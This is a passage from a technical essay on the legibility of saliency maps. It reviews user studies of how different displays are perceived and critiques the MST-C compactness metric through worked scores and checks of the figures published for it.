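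Negative attributions also clutter saliency maps. In the fireboat map, they always occurred next to positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. Showing both then adds marks but little information. In other images, a whole feature counts against the predicted class, and a viewer would want to know that. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend showing experts both signs at first, then hiding the negative ones if they are mostly redundant.

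### Removing specks and filling holes

To make the marks clearer, they used two standard image-processing operations. Opening slides a small window over the map and removes stray specks by keeping only the marks large enough to contain the window. Closing fills any gap between marks that is too small to contain the window.

Maps A, B and C from the previous section show how strongly opening and closing can alter a picture. With a window of 2 by 2 pixels, neither operation changes the square in map A or the two bars in map C. Opening deletes all sixteen dots of map B and leaves a blank image. Closing joins the same dots into a solid square of 7 by 7 pixels, which raises the number of bright pixels from 16 to 49. A viewer therefore sees either a blank image or a large square instead of the sixteen dots, depending on which operation comes first.

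Sundararajan and colleagues warn that cleaning up the display could hide what the model did, since a model may rely on a texture that looks like noise. They suggest making the cleanup operations a separate setting that the user can adjust. They also note that people may start to ignore a cluttered explanation, while one that shows only what an expert expects may encourage confirmation bias and hide cases in which the model reasoned differently from the expert.

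### What five eye doctors preferred

The same paper reports a user study with five ophthalmologists and a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Two of the five graded each photograph, then saw two displays of the same attributions side by side and chose the one that better supported their evaluation.

For 87 images, the doctors chose between the literal display and a clipped one, and they preferred the literal display by about two to one. They reported that the literal display more often missed important features, while the clipped display more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The study used much stronger clipping than the fireboat example, so this result does not count against the clipping there. It capped values at the 95th percentile, so that one pixel in twenty appeared at full strength instead of one in a hundred, and set everything below the 30th percentile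 to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves think these settings were probably too aggressive.

For another 51 images, the doctors chose between the clipped display and outlines. A program drew the outlines by dividing the marked area into connected regions, keeping those with the most attribution and tracing their borders. The doctors preferred outlines by about two to one, even though outlines missed features more often. In 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines, the doctor gave a missed feature as a reason.

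Sundararajan and colleagues credit the result to Morphological Clarity, but an outline removes small marks, reduces the number of regions and uncovers the photograph, and a doctor could have preferred it for any of these reasons. The analysis also treats every judgement as independent, although all of them came from only five people. The study measured which display the doctors liked, not whether any display improved their diagnoses. It does show that experts can react quite differently to two pictures of identical attributions.

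### Colour and other ways of marking

In the colormap study by Labarta and colleagues, people with visual impairments reported the least extra effort with blue-white-red (a rank-biserial correlation of 0.34), more with Cividis (0.47) and the most with Coolwarm (0.57). The gap in efficiency followed the same order. A designer therefore cannot assume that an accessible palette will make a heatmap easier to read.

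The way a program marks important words in a text also affects readers. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) tested this in medical articles. For systematic reviews, readers gave words with a coloured background an average helpfulness rating of 2.58, compared with 1.75 for words marked with bars. Bars also got lower ratings for the other types of article, by amounts that varied with the type.

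### Masks, contours and heatmaps

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) ran the most detailed experiment on how people perceive saliency maps, reported in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*. They divided 90 people, 49 recruited through the online platform Prolific and 41 at a college, into three groups of 30. One group saw the maps as masks, which show only the pixels above a threshold. Another saw contours, five curves that each join points of equal attribution, like the height lines on a hiking map. The third saw ordinary heatmaps.

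All the maps came from Grad-CAM and a ResNet-50 network. Each participant completed 60 trials. Each trial showed a photograph with one object outlined, along with a 3-by-3 grid of versions of the same saliency map that differed in settings such as the mask threshold. Participants selected every version that captured the object faithfully, from none to all nine. They had to consider whether the marked regions covered most of the object, stayed within it, and included its most characteristic parts.

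Zhao and colleagues chose maps that fitted their objects imperfectly, since people would probably agree about clear cases however the maps were displayed. A third of the maps covered too much, marking at least 75% of the object but with at most 25% of the marked area on it. Another third covered too little, marking at most 25% of the object but with at least 75% of the marked area on it. The rest partially overlapped the object.

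Participants accepted an average of 3.59 map versions that covered too much, but only 2.41 that covered too little. They seem to have tolerated extra marks as long as the object was covered. The preference was stronger for contours and heatmaps than for masks. When maps covered too much, participants accepted 4.24 versions with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks.

The display had no significant effect on its own, but it mattered more as the maps fitted the object better. Zhao and colleagues measured the fit by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the marks and the object divided by the total area they cover, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each rise of 0.1, the number of accepted versions increased by about 0.85 with contours, 0.80 with heatmaps and 0.44 with masks. A heatmap lets viewers discount faint regions, whereas a mask shows every region at the same strength.

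People did not accept contours significantly more or less often than heatmaps. Contours seemed to take more mental effort, with an average rating of 5.6 compared with 4.97 for heatmaps, though the margins of error overlapped.

The settings people chose also depended on the map. They preferred a higher threshold, which shrinks the marked area, when a map covered too much, and a lower one when it covered too little. A designer can therefore partly correct a poor fit by changing the display, but a score computed at one fixed threshold does not show this.

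Zhao and colleagues also expected the object's shape to affect people's judgements, since a simple shape should be easier to compare with the marks. They measured simplicity by dividing the perimeter of the object's convex hull, the smallest convex shape around it, by the perimeter of the object itself. A ball scores 1, and a chair with thin legs scores much less. People accepted more versions when the outline was complex. Perhaps people expect less precision from a blurred map when the object is intricate, but the researchers did not test that.

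Participants judged whether a map aligned with an object, not whether it was legible. A viewer may reject a map because its marks are hard to make out or because they are clear but in the wrong place, and the responses do not distinguish between these reasons. The study also used only Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and smooth, so participants never saw the speckle that makes pixel-level maps hard to read.

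### A simple statistic that predicted responses

Zhao and colleagues recorded each map's entropy and found that higher entropy was associated with lower acceptance. In a model that predicted whether a person would select a version, the coefficient for entropy was −2.05 for masks and −1.85 for contours, both highly significant. They report no such coefficient for heatmaps. In a separate model of the number of accepted versions, the overall effect was smaller than its margin of error (−0.48 ± 0.80), but entropy clearly mattered more for some types of fit than for others. The effect was strongest for maps that covered too much. Among these, a low-entropy map of a bird received six positive responses, while a high-entropy map of a rose hip, with marks in a complicated pattern, received two.

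This is some evidence in favour of simple statistics, since entropy helped to predict what people accepted even though it does not depend on position. The shuffling argument does not rule this out, because every map in the experiment was a smooth enlargement of a small grid, so a map with few strong values could hardly scatter them as single pixels. More varied maps could have the same entropy but very different shapes.

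The design of the experiment may also explain part of the effect, as Zhao and colleagues themselves say. If a map consists mostly of very high and very low values, changing the threshold barely alters the picture, and all nine versions look alike. A participant who accepts one will probably accept most of the others. The number of accepted versions therefore partly reflects how stable the picture is under different settings.

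The result also doesn't carry over directly to Complexity, which is the entropy of the pixels' shares of the total. Zhao and colleagues describe their measure as the variation of saliency levels within a map, which suggests that they computed how evenly the pixels are distributed over the levels of brightness. If so, a map with the same value everywhere has the lowest possible entropy, 0, but the highest possible Complexity. The evenly marked forest that Klotz and colleagues found easy to interpret would then score very low on Zhao and colleagues' measure and very high on Complexity.

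### Spread, clustering and cohesion

Three properties describe how the salient pixels of a map are arranged. Spread is how large an area of the image they extend over, clustering is how many separate groups they form, and cohesion is how closely neighbouring ones lie to one another. A map is compact if it combines a small spread with high cohesion. Rough versions of all three are easy to work out for the maps that the simple statistics could not tell apart:

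| Property | Rough measure | Map A (square) | Map B (dots) | Map C (two bars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Pixels in the smallest rectangle around all the marks | 16 | 49 | 32 |
| Clustering | Groups of touching pixels | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Cohesion | Distance from a bright pixel to the nearest other one | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Other writers use the terms differently. DFKI's catalogue of evaluation measures lists two measures under "cohesion": the area of the smallest rectangle around the marks, called spread here, and the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels. It describes small regions and smooth maps as easier to understand, but cites no test with viewers for either claim.

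Mesgari and colleagues base their measure, MST-C, on the claim that a map is more legible when its salient pixels lie in a small area and form a few cohesive clusters. In support, they cite the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the colour study by Labarta and colleagues, and a benchmark built on human ratings. The colour study did not vary the arrangement of the pixels, and Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which used Grad-CAM maps, relates to the claim only indirectly.

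### How much of the image the marks cover

The evidence on spread is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that people preferred too much marking to too little, which seems to conflict with the idea that a smaller marked area is better. But they measured coverage relative to an object, and a map that covers too little of a large object can still mark more of the picture than one that covers too much of a small one. The thresholds people selected suggest they wanted the marks to fit the object, whatever its size.

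The ophthalmologists, by contrast, preferred the display with fewer visible marks. But their reasons were about relevance to the diagnosis, and they already had a diagnosis in mind when they chose. Neither experiment tested whether people can make out a small marked area more easily than a large one.

### How many groups the marks form

For clustering, Mesgari and colleagues cite a 2022 case study of melanoma, a form of skin cancer, by Bokadia and colleagues. They say Bokadia and colleagues argued that explanations are easier to interpret when they form visually coherent regions than when they consist of fragmented responses at single pixels. That fits Mesgari and colleagues' claim, but it doesn't establish whether two groups are harder to read than one, or ten harder than five.

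Zhao and colleagues give the example of a saliency map of a polar bear with two bright regions, on the upper and lower body, joined by a darker strip at the waist. A participant who saw it as a heatmap accepted six versions, while another who saw it as masks accepted three. In the masks, the strip had disappeared and the bear was in two pieces, which Zhao and colleagues think the second participant found harder to tolerate. If they are right, clustering affected the judgement, and the display determined the number of clusters. But the example involves only two people.

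Gestalt psychologists showed in the early twentieth century that people tend to see marks that lie close together as a single group. Twelve dots in three tight bunches, for example, look like three things. This general finding supports the idea that viewers of saliency maps take in groups instead of single pixels. It also shows why counting groups by which pixels touch can give a misleading number. Map B has sixteen groups by that count, but most people would probably see one regular grid. Whether marks look close together depends on the distances in the rest of the picture.

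There is similar evidence about shape. Zhao and colleagues cite psychological research in which people took more time and effort to process complex shapes and found them harder to remember. A single region with a ragged edge might therefore be harder to take in than two plain rectangles, even though it scores better for clustering. Zhao and colleagues' own result for object outlines does not test this, because they counted how many versions people accepted and did not measure how hard the shapes were to take in.

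### Speckle and smoothness

The most relevant recent evidence is about cohesion. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares plain gradient maps from three versions of the same classifiers. One version was trained normally, and the other two were trained on adversarial images. One of those two also had an added block that slightly blurs the network's internal feature maps.

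They showed the maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps for 20 small images, without knowing which model a map came from, and later chose the most comprehensible of three maps side by side. The sparseness figures are averages over 1,000 test images from each dataset:

| Training | Sparseness, clothing images (FMNIST) | Sparseness, CIFAR-10 | "Sufficient information", out of 5 | Chosen as most comprehensible |
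|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.49 | 2.08 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 0.74 | 0.68 | 2.99 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 0.73 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 58% |

Sparseness and the ratings were both higher with adversarial training than with ordinary training, as a supporter of the Gini index would expect. Smoothing then left sparseness almost unchanged, but twice as many students chose the smoothed maps as the most comprehensible, a difference that sparseness cannot explain. Students often commented that the ordinary maps were "too noisy" and the adversarial ones "sharper but incomplete", and praised the smoothed maps for showing important features without excessive noise.

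These comments suggest that arrangement made the difference, but the study does not prove it. Each of the three maps came from a different model, and the models may have relied on different parts of the image. Bhusal and colleagues did not measure spread, clustering or cohesion, so we don't know which of these changed, or by how much. Some students also praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which again mixes legibility with alignment. Trust, which the students rated separately, hardly differed between the two kinds of adversarial training (3.08 and 3.14).

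*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments on whether saliency maps help people predict what a model will do. Plain gradient maps were the best method for pictures of leaves, where they did not look noisy, and the worst for a model that relied on the background, where they looked noisy. The model and the task also differed between these cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cohesion either.

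It is also unclear how to measure the clutter that viewers complain about. *SketchXplain* (2026) compared saliency maps with line drawings using two proxies for visual complexity, image file size and local entropy. The saliency maps had the smallest files, which suggests they were the simplest, but they had higher local entropy than the line drawings, which suggests they were more complex. *SketchXplain* acknowledges this inconsistency.

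### Studies of whole methods

Other recent studies compare whole attribution methods. For *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four kinds of map for each of four images. They preferred a method that divides the photograph into regions following the shapes in it and gives each region an attribution. The methods' rankings differed significantly (p = 0.0002), but the analysis treats the 80 rankings as independent even though each person supplied four. The paper calls the study small and preliminary. The result is consistent with a preference for coherent regions, but the methods also compute importance differently, so the regions they highlight may differ in location as well as form. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) also compared whole methods, with 166 participants.

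No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied spread, clustering or cohesion one at a time. Artificial maps would make part of this easy. For example, moving the two bars of map C closer until only one empty column separates them shrinks the rectangle around them from 32 pixels to 20, but doesn't change the number of groups or the distance between neighbouring pixels. An experimenter could time how long people take to say how many bars there are, or ask them to draw what they saw. The experiment would not use a classifier, so differences between models could not affect the answers.

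Cohesion is harder to isolate because moving the pixels of a solid block apart also splits it into separate groups, if groups are defined by touching pixels, and usually enlarges the area it occupies. An experimenter would have to test several combinations of cohesion and clustering and estimate their effects statistically.

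## How Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness is computed

MST-C, which Mesgari and colleagues published in March 2026, combines spread and cohesion in one number. The calculation uses the saliency map but not the model or the photograph. It treats the salient pixels as points on a plane and joins them with the shortest possible network of straight links. The score depends on the network's length and the size of the area the points spread over.

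### Six steps

1. Take the absolute value of every attribution.
2. Keep the top 20% of pixels. Each becomes a point at its row and column, and its attribution plays no further part.
3. Link each point to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 500, and record the length of every link in pixels.
4. Find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points without loops, and add up its links to get the length L.
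5. Find the convex hull of the points and measure its area A.
6. Multiply the spread term 1/√A by the cohesion term n/L, where n is the number of salient pixels, and multiply the result by the diagonal of the image.

For an image h pixels high and w pixels wide, the score is

MST-C = (1/√A) × (n/L) × √(h² + w²)

A higher score means a more compact map. The spread term falls as the points cover a larger area, and the cohesion term falls as the links get longer. The cohesion term is almost exactly 1 divided by the average link length, because a tree that joins n points always has n − 1 links. Since the two terms are multiplied, doubling the length of the tree lowers the score as much as making the hull four times as large.

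### Scores for maps A, B and C

The three small maps that the simple statistics could not distinguish are easy to score by hand. The calculation below counts all 16 of their bright pixels as salient, although they make up slightly more than 20% of the grid.

A program can find the tree by going through the links from shortest to longest and accepting each one unless it would close a loop. In map C (the two bars), it first accepts links of length 1 between touching pixels, seven in each bar. Any further link inside a bar would close a loop. The shortest links between the bars have length 5, and the program accepts one of them. The tree is then complete, with a length of 7 + 7 + 5 = 19.

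The hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around pins at the centres of the salient pixels. For map C it is a rectangle 7 wide and 3 high, with an area of 21. This is smaller than the 32 pixels inside the rectangle around the bars, because the hull's edges run through the centres of the outermost pixels and cut off their outer halves.

| | Map A (square) | Map B (dots) | Map C (two bars) |
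|---|---|---|---|
| Tree length L | 15 | 30 | 19 |
| Hull area A | 9 | 36 | 21 |
| Cohesion term n/L | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Spread term 1/√A | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MST-C | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

MST-C separates all three maps, ranking the square first and the dots last. Both terms contribute, as the bars score 21% lower than the square on cohesion and 35% lower on spread.

These proportions change on a larger image. If every pixel of the three maps becomes a block of 28 by 28 pixels, each map fills an image of 224 by 224. The pictures would look the same to a viewer, but the square now scores 2.9, the bars 2.0 and the dots 1.6. The order is the same, but the square now scores less than twice as much as the dots, down from four times as much.

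The main reason is that a "dot" now consists of 784 touching pixels. On the small grid, all fifteen links in map B had length 2. In the enlarged version, 12,528 links have length 1 and only fifteen are longer, so the cohesion term rises from 0.53 to 0.97. For the two bars it rises from 0.84 to 0.99, and they still score lower than the square almost entirely because of the hull. MST-C scores are therefore comparable only between maps of the same resolution, and a small example makes the cohesion term look more sensitive to gaps than it is in practice.

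### Choosing the number of neighbours

The top 20% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is about 10,035 pixels, with about 50 million possible links between them. Linking each pixel only to its 500 nearest neighbours leaves at most five million. But the network may then split into separate pieces, in which case no tree can join all the pixels.

Maier, Hein and von Luxburg (2009), in *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters*, treated each such piece as a cluster. They proved that, for large random samples from groups with empty space between them, the pieces match the true groups with high probability when k is anywhere from a multiple of log n to a multiple of n. Mesgari and colleagues instead need a network in one piece, and recommend k = 500 because every map they tested gave a single piece at that value.

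Linking each pixel only to its 500 nearest neighbours might leave other maps disconnected. In a solid region, even a pixel at a square corner has its 500 nearest neighbours within about 25 pixels, so two large solid regions further apart than that would have no link between them. If the program added up a separate tree for each region, the score would not include the gap between them.

A Delaunay triangulation, which joins neighbouring points into triangles, avoids the need to choose k. It always contains a minimum spanning tree and has fewer than three links per point, or about 30,000 links in total here. The calculations in the rest of this section assume that every possible link is available.

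### The scale of the printed scores

The scores that Mesgari and colleagues print are around a hundred times larger than the formula gives. For Integrated Gradients on a ResNet, they report an average tree length of 12,463, a hull value of 220.07 and an MST-C of 116.03. The hull value cannot be an area, because 10,035 pixels do not fit into an area of 220. It makes sense as √A. The hull would then have an area of about 48,400, which is 97% of the largest possible hull in an image of this size. With a diagonal of 316.8, the formula gives

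(10,035 / 12,463) × (1 / 220.07) × 316.8 = 1.16

This matches the printed score if the printed scores include an extra factor of 100. A small difference remains, as expected, because the average of 250 scores is not quite the same as a score calculated from averages. All scores below use the printed scale.

A solid square of 100 by 100 pixels contains almost exactly a fifth of the image. Its links all have length 1, its hull measures 99 by 99, and it scores 320, which is close to the maximum when the threshold keeps 20% of the pixels. A stricter threshold raises the maximum, because fewer pixels fit into a smaller hull. If the threshold kept only the top 10%, a solid square would score about 450.

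Mesgari and colleagues give 1/√(hw) as the lower bound of the two terms multiplied together, which is 141 on the printed scale. This bound is wrong, since 14 of the 17 average scores in the paper are below 141. The spread term never falls below 1/√(hw), because the hull cannot be larger than the image. But the bound also requires the cohesion term to be at least 1, which happens only if nearly every link joins two touching pixels.

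Scattering the salient pixels as evenly as possible gives a more realistic minimum. If neighbouring salient pixels are a knight's move apart, one pixel in five is salient and every link has length √5, or about 2.24. This pattern scores about 64, so in practice scores range from roughly 64 to 320. The two LRP maps with almost identical Effective Complexity have 50% and 39% of a solid square's score.

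The formula is also undefined when the hull has no area, because it would divide by zero. Mesgari and colleagues have a separate rule for maps that have fewer than three salient pixels or whose salient pixels all lie on one line. Neither case can arise with 10,035 salient pixels, since a straight line in the image holds at most 224.

### Separate regions

Mesgari and colleagues intend the formula to favour a few cohesive clusters. The scores below show how far it does so at full size. They come from applying the formula to invented arrangements of simple shapes, not from the paper, and each arrangement has between 10,000 and 10,200 salient pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

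| Arrangement of the salient pixels | n/L | √A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, 100 by 100 | 1.00 | 99 | 320 |
| Strip, 223 by 45 | 1.00 | 99 | 321 |
| Round disc | 1.00 | 100 | 317 |
| Two bars, each 50 wide and 100 high, 80 pixels apart | 0.99 | 133 | 237 |
| Ten stripes, each 10 wide and 100 high, over the same total width | 0.99 | 133 | 237 |
| Frame around the edge of the image, 12 pixels thick | 1.00 | 223 | 142 |
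| Square with four stray pixels in the corners of the image | 0.97 | 223 | 137 |
| One pixel in five, evenly scattered | 0.45 | 223 | 64 |

Cutting the square down the middle and moving the halves 80 pixels apart lowers the score from 320 to 237. Nearly all of the drop comes from the hull, which now also encloses the empty space between the halves. The tree's length grows by only 0.8%, because a link of length 80 replaces just one of its 9,999 links of length 1.

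The same thing happens when lawyers and political scientists measure the compactness of electoral districts, which in some American states may consist of separate pieces. According to *Gerrymandering and Compactness* (2018), enclosing all the pieces in a single hull tends to lower the district's score, because the empty space between them counts against it however compact each piece is.

A single hull penalises distance between regions, but not their number. The ten stripes in the table have the same hull as the two bars, and their trees are equally long because the nine gaps between the stripes add as much length as the single wide gap between the bars. The two maps therefore get the same score, although one shows two objects and the other ten. If the number of clusters affects legibility, as Mesgari and colleagues assume, MST-C does not capture that effect here.

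The number of groups noticeably affects the cohesion term only when there are hundreds of them. A thousand groups of ten pixels, with each group three pixels from the next, would have a tree about 12,000 pixels long and a cohesion term of 0.83. Integrated Gradients on the ResNet scores 0.81, with an average link of 1.24 pixels. The cohesion term is therefore best understood as a measure of speckle rather than clustering. Measuring speckle is still useful, because the students in the study by Bhusal and colleagues complained about it in the ordinary gradient maps.

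The tree contains the information that the score loses. Schmeja and Klessen, in *Evolving structures of star-forming clusters*, used minimum spanning trees and convex hulls to describe how young stars are arranged in the sky. To find groups within a cluster, they removed every link longer than the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. In two of the three regions they examined, only solitary stars at the outskirts separated, while the third eventually broke into two parts of roughly equal size. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, the same operation would divide the bars into two groups and the stripes into ten. MST-C instead adds up the lengths of all the links, and a few long ones make little difference among ten thousand.

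Schmeja and Klessen also combine the tree with the hull differently, dividing the average link by √(A/n), roughly the spacing the stars would have if they were spread evenly over the hull. Enlarging the whole pattern doesn't change their result, because the links and the hull grow together. In MST-C, longer links and a larger hull both lower the score, so the same pattern scores lower when it takes up more of the image. This suits a measure meant to reward a small spread, but a low score can come from large gaps, a large pattern or both, and readers also need L and A to tell which.

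### Long, ragged and hollow shapes

A strip across almost the whole width of the image scores 321, one point more than the square. The scores are close because stretching a solid rectangle does not change its area, and its hull is the rectangle itself. The strip scores slightly higher because more of its pixels lie on the edge, where the hull cuts off their outer halves. A round disc, which most people would call the most compact shape, scores slightly less than either.

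*The Gerrymandering Jumble* (Bar-Natan, Najt and Schutzman, 2019) describes the same weakness in the convex hull score for electoral districts, which divides the area of a district by the area of its hull. A very long, thin rectangle gets a perfect score, although it does not look compact. Another common measure, the Polsby-Popper score, compares the area with the square of the perimeter and gives such a rectangle a very poor result. But it also gives a very poor result to a roughly circular district with a jagged border, because the border is so long, even though people may see the district as compact and its hull score is excellent.

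MST-C behaves like the hull score in both cases. A ragged border adds nothing to the tree as long as the pixels touch, and it enlarges the hull only a little. An additional measure could detect elongation. Schmeja and Klessen divide the radius of a circle enclosing all the points by the radius of a circle with the same area as the hull. The result is about 1.25 for the square and 2.0 for the strip.

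A measure of legibility may not need to detect elongation. Electoral compactness is meant to reveal districts that someone may have drawn for political advantage, and a long tendril is a reason for suspicion. On a heatmap, a long bar may be as easy to make out as a square, and it may be the right shape for a snake or a mast. The measure's insensitivity to elongation is therefore a problem with the name "compactness" more than with its use for measuring legibility.

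Hollow shapes are a more serious problem. The frame in the table is a single connected region with a simple form, and most viewers could easily describe it. It scores 142, less than half the square's score and not far above the 116 of the speckled Integrated Gradients maps, because the hull includes the whole interior of the image. A map that marks the outline of a large object would lose points in the same way, as would one that marks a curved object such as a banana or a coiled rope.

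### A few stray pixels

The hull has to contain every salient pixel, so the outermost ones determine its size. Moving four of the 10,000 pixels in a solid square at the middle of the image to the image's four corners makes a change many viewers would not notice. But the score drops from 320 to 137, a loss of 57%, of which the longer tree accounts for only about 3%.

Grainy methods almost always leave some salient pixels near the border of the image, which is why the average hull for Integrated Gradients is 97% of the maximum. When the hull covers nearly the whole image, the spread term barely differs between maps. Whether most of the salient pixels gather around the object or fill the image evenly then affects the score only through the length of the tree. For such maps, MST-C is in effect the cohesion term multiplied by a constant of about 142.

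Removing long links before measuring the hull would solve the problem in the example. The four links to the corners are each about 88 pixels long, far more than three standard deviations above the average, and without them the score would return to 320. This step would help less with real speckle, where the outermost pixels usually have other specks nearby and no single link is unusually long. Another option would be to calculate the hull from only the most central salient pixels, such as the central 95%, though this adds another setting to justify.

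### Strength of the marks

After the second step, a pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the strongest one in the map. Mesgari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since the score can't reflect finer differences in value. The score also doesn't change if the map is clipped, if the square root of the absolute values is taken to brighten faint areas, or if the values are adjusted in any other way that keeps their order.

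Selecting a fixed percentage of pixels can also add marks that are too faint to see. For example, a map might have one bright object of 50 by 50 pixels, 5% of the image, on a background of very faint noise. On the screen it looks like a bright square on black. To reach 20%, the program has to add the 7,500 or so strongest pixels from the noise. These are scattered over the whole image, so the hull grows to cover almost all of it. The map then cannot score more than 142, although it would be among the easiest to read.

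If the background is exactly zero, the score depends on whether the program keeps pixels equal to the 80th percentile or only those above it. More than 80% of the pixels are then zero, so the 80th percentile is also zero. Keeping only the pixels above it selects just the bright object, which gets a very high score of about 650, while including those equal to it selects the entire image, which scores 142. This can matter for Grad-CAM, which can leave large parts of a map at zero.

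The evenly marked forest that Klotz and colleagues describe raises a related problem, because slight variations decide which fifth of the pixels counts as salient. If the variations are gradual, the selected pixels may form one region and score well, but if they are random, the score will be low. A viewer would see an evenly coloured forest in both cases.

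## What experiments with MST-C found

Mesgari and colleagues tested MST-C on 250 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a public collection with 20 classes of objects such as aeroplanes, cats and motorcycles. They resized the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and fed them to three networks. ResNet34, a residual network, and VGG-16, an older design without shortcut connections, are classifiers that learned from the labelled photographs of ImageNet. SimCLR learned from photographs without labels. It turns a picture into a list of numbers rather than class scores, so its maps show how much each pixel affects the overall size of those numbers.

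For each network they computed maps with Integrated Gradients, SHAP (in the GradientSHAP approximation) and three versions of LRP. They added Grad-CAM for the two classifiers, making 17 pairings of method and network. LRP-ε gives grainy maps, while the composites LRP-ε-γ-zᴮ and LRP-ε-z⁺-flat give smoother ones. "Flat" is a rule for the network's first layer that divides each neuron's share of the relevance equally among all the pixels it covers, which slightly blurs the map.

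The main results use 500 neighbours per pixel and the top 20% of pixels.

### Scores by method and network

The table gives the average MST-C over the 250 images, with the standard deviation.

| Method | ResNet34 | VGG-16 | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 ± 48 | 198 ± 39 | – |
| LRP-ε-z⁺-flat | 145 ± 12 | 140 ± 6 | 136 ± 10 |
| LRP-ε-γ-zᴮ | 131 ± 3 | 135 ± 2 | 130 ± 6 |
| LRP-ε | 131 ± 11 | 119 ± 5 | 120 ± 8 |
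| SHAP | 116 ± 6 | 118 ± 7 | 122 ± 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 116 ± 4 | 118 ± 7 | 119 ± 7 |

With these settings, a solid square would score 320 and randomly placed pixels would score roughly 90. Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore score much closer to random pixels than to a solid square.

Grad-CAM leads by a wide margin, mainly because of its small hull. On ResNet, its hull has the area of a square 124 pixels wide, compared with 220 pixels for Integrated Gradients. That difference alone would raise the score by 77%, and the shorter tree would add another 24%.

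The LRP composites show how hard it is to score well without a small hull. On VGG-16, the average link in an LRP-ε-z⁺-flat map is only 1.04 pixels long, so the map has hardly any speckle. But some salient pixels lie near the edges of the image, so the hull covers almost the whole image. The score is 140, only 22 points higher than for Integrated Gradients.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have almost the same scores, which makes sense because both average gradients between a baseline and the photograph. Mesgari and colleagues report that SHAP has a consistently smaller hull and more variable scores than Integrated Gradients. Both statements are true for ResNet and SimCLR but not for VGG-16, where these two methods and LRP-ε all lie within about one point of each other. The abstract's claim that MST-C "reliably distinguishes between explanation methods" therefore holds better for broad groups,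 such as coarse maps and grainy ones, than for individual methods.

The choice of network changes the scores for Integrated Gradients and SHAP by less than 5%, but Grad-CAM scores a third higher on ResNet than on VGG-16. Mesgari and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet's shortcut connections and the way it pools high-level features. Grid size could also explain it, since a coarser grid tends to produce larger blobs, and the last convolutional layer has a 7-by-7 grid in ResNet34 but a 14-by-14 grid in VGG-16. Mesgari and colleagues did not compare the networks at equal grid sizes.

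They also describe Grad-CAM and LRP-ε-z⁺-flat as less stable because their standard deviations are larger. But these standard deviations measure variation between photographs. A map that follows the object should be more compact for a distant aeroplane than for a cat that fills the picture, so some of this variation may be what a good method would produce.

Some of the printed standard deviations for the components can't be right. For Grad-CAM on ResNet, the average tree length is 10,052, with a standard deviation of 3,066. A tree through 10,035 pixels is at least 10,034 long, so the average is only 18 above the minimum. With an average that close to the minimum, 250 values could not have a standard deviation above about 280. Perhaps the number of salient pixels varied between images, although Mesgari and colleagues say it was constant. Grad-CAM sets large parts of some maps to zero, and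 the threshold may then have kept too few or too many pixels. If so, the Grad-CAM scores are not strictly comparable with the rest. A misprint is also possible, since one of the hull figures for VGG-16 also has an impossible standard deviation.

### A higher score from an artefact

LRP-ε scores 131 on ResNet but 119 and 120 on the other two networks. Mesgari and colleagues found that the salient pixels in the ResNet maps had broken up into isolated clusters. They attribute this to an artefact of downsampling, the step in which a network shrinks its grids, and say that it inflated the score.

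*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a likely mechanism. ResNet34 has 1-by-1 convolutions that move two positions at a time, so they read only one position in four, on a fixed grid. During backpropagation, only those positions receive any gradient from these convolutions. This is a more extreme form of the checkerboard in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, where every pixel still received some gradient.

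A regular grid can push strong attributions into small clumps. The pixels within a clump touch one another, so the tree gets shorter. The average link is 1.15 pixels long on ResNet and 1.21 on VGG-16, and the hull is also slightly smaller.

The explanation may be incomplete, because the usual SimCLR network is a ResNet with the same kind of shortcut, and LRP-ε did not score higher there. Whatever its cause, the artefact matters for interpreting MST-C scores. On ResNet, LRP-ε and LRP-ε-γ-zᴮ have the same average score, 131, but Mesgari and colleagues describe the LRP-ε-γ-zᴮ maps as concentrated around a coherent core and the LRP-ε maps as fragmented by the artefact. Someone with only the scores would conclude that the two kinds of map are equally legible.

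### Overlap with the simple statistics

Mesgari and colleagues correlated MST-C with Sparseness, Complexity and Effective Complexity, using the versions in the Quantus toolkit. On all three networks, MST-C tended to rise with Sparseness and fall as the other two rose. They suggest that maps with high entropy often look like noise, with strong pixels scattered over the image, while maps with low entropy tend to have their strong pixels in one place. MST-C did not correlate consistently with measures of faithfulness or localization.

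MST-C's highest correlation with Sparseness was 0.85, for one combination of method and network. At that correlation, a straight-line prediction from Sparseness would account for 72% of the variation in MST-C between images (0.85² ≈ 0.72). If the MST-C scores had a standard deviation of 10, the typical error of that prediction would be about 5 points. For such a combination, MST-C would rank most maps in roughly the same order as Sparseness, which doesn't depend on position.

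A correlation of 0.85 is stronger than the agreement Saifullah and colleagues found among the simple statistics, although they used different data and a different kind of correlation. It is high for a measure meant to capture what Sparseness leaves out.

Even so, this correlation does not make MST-C redundant. Other combinations had lower correlations, and a correlation within one method is weak evidence about comparisons between methods. Anything MST-C adds is also part of the unexplained 28% of the variance. Some of that variance presumably reflects arrangement that a viewer would notice, and some comes from details such as a few stray pixels that stretch the hull. Correlations with other formulas cannot show how much of it is useful.

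### Three pairs of maps

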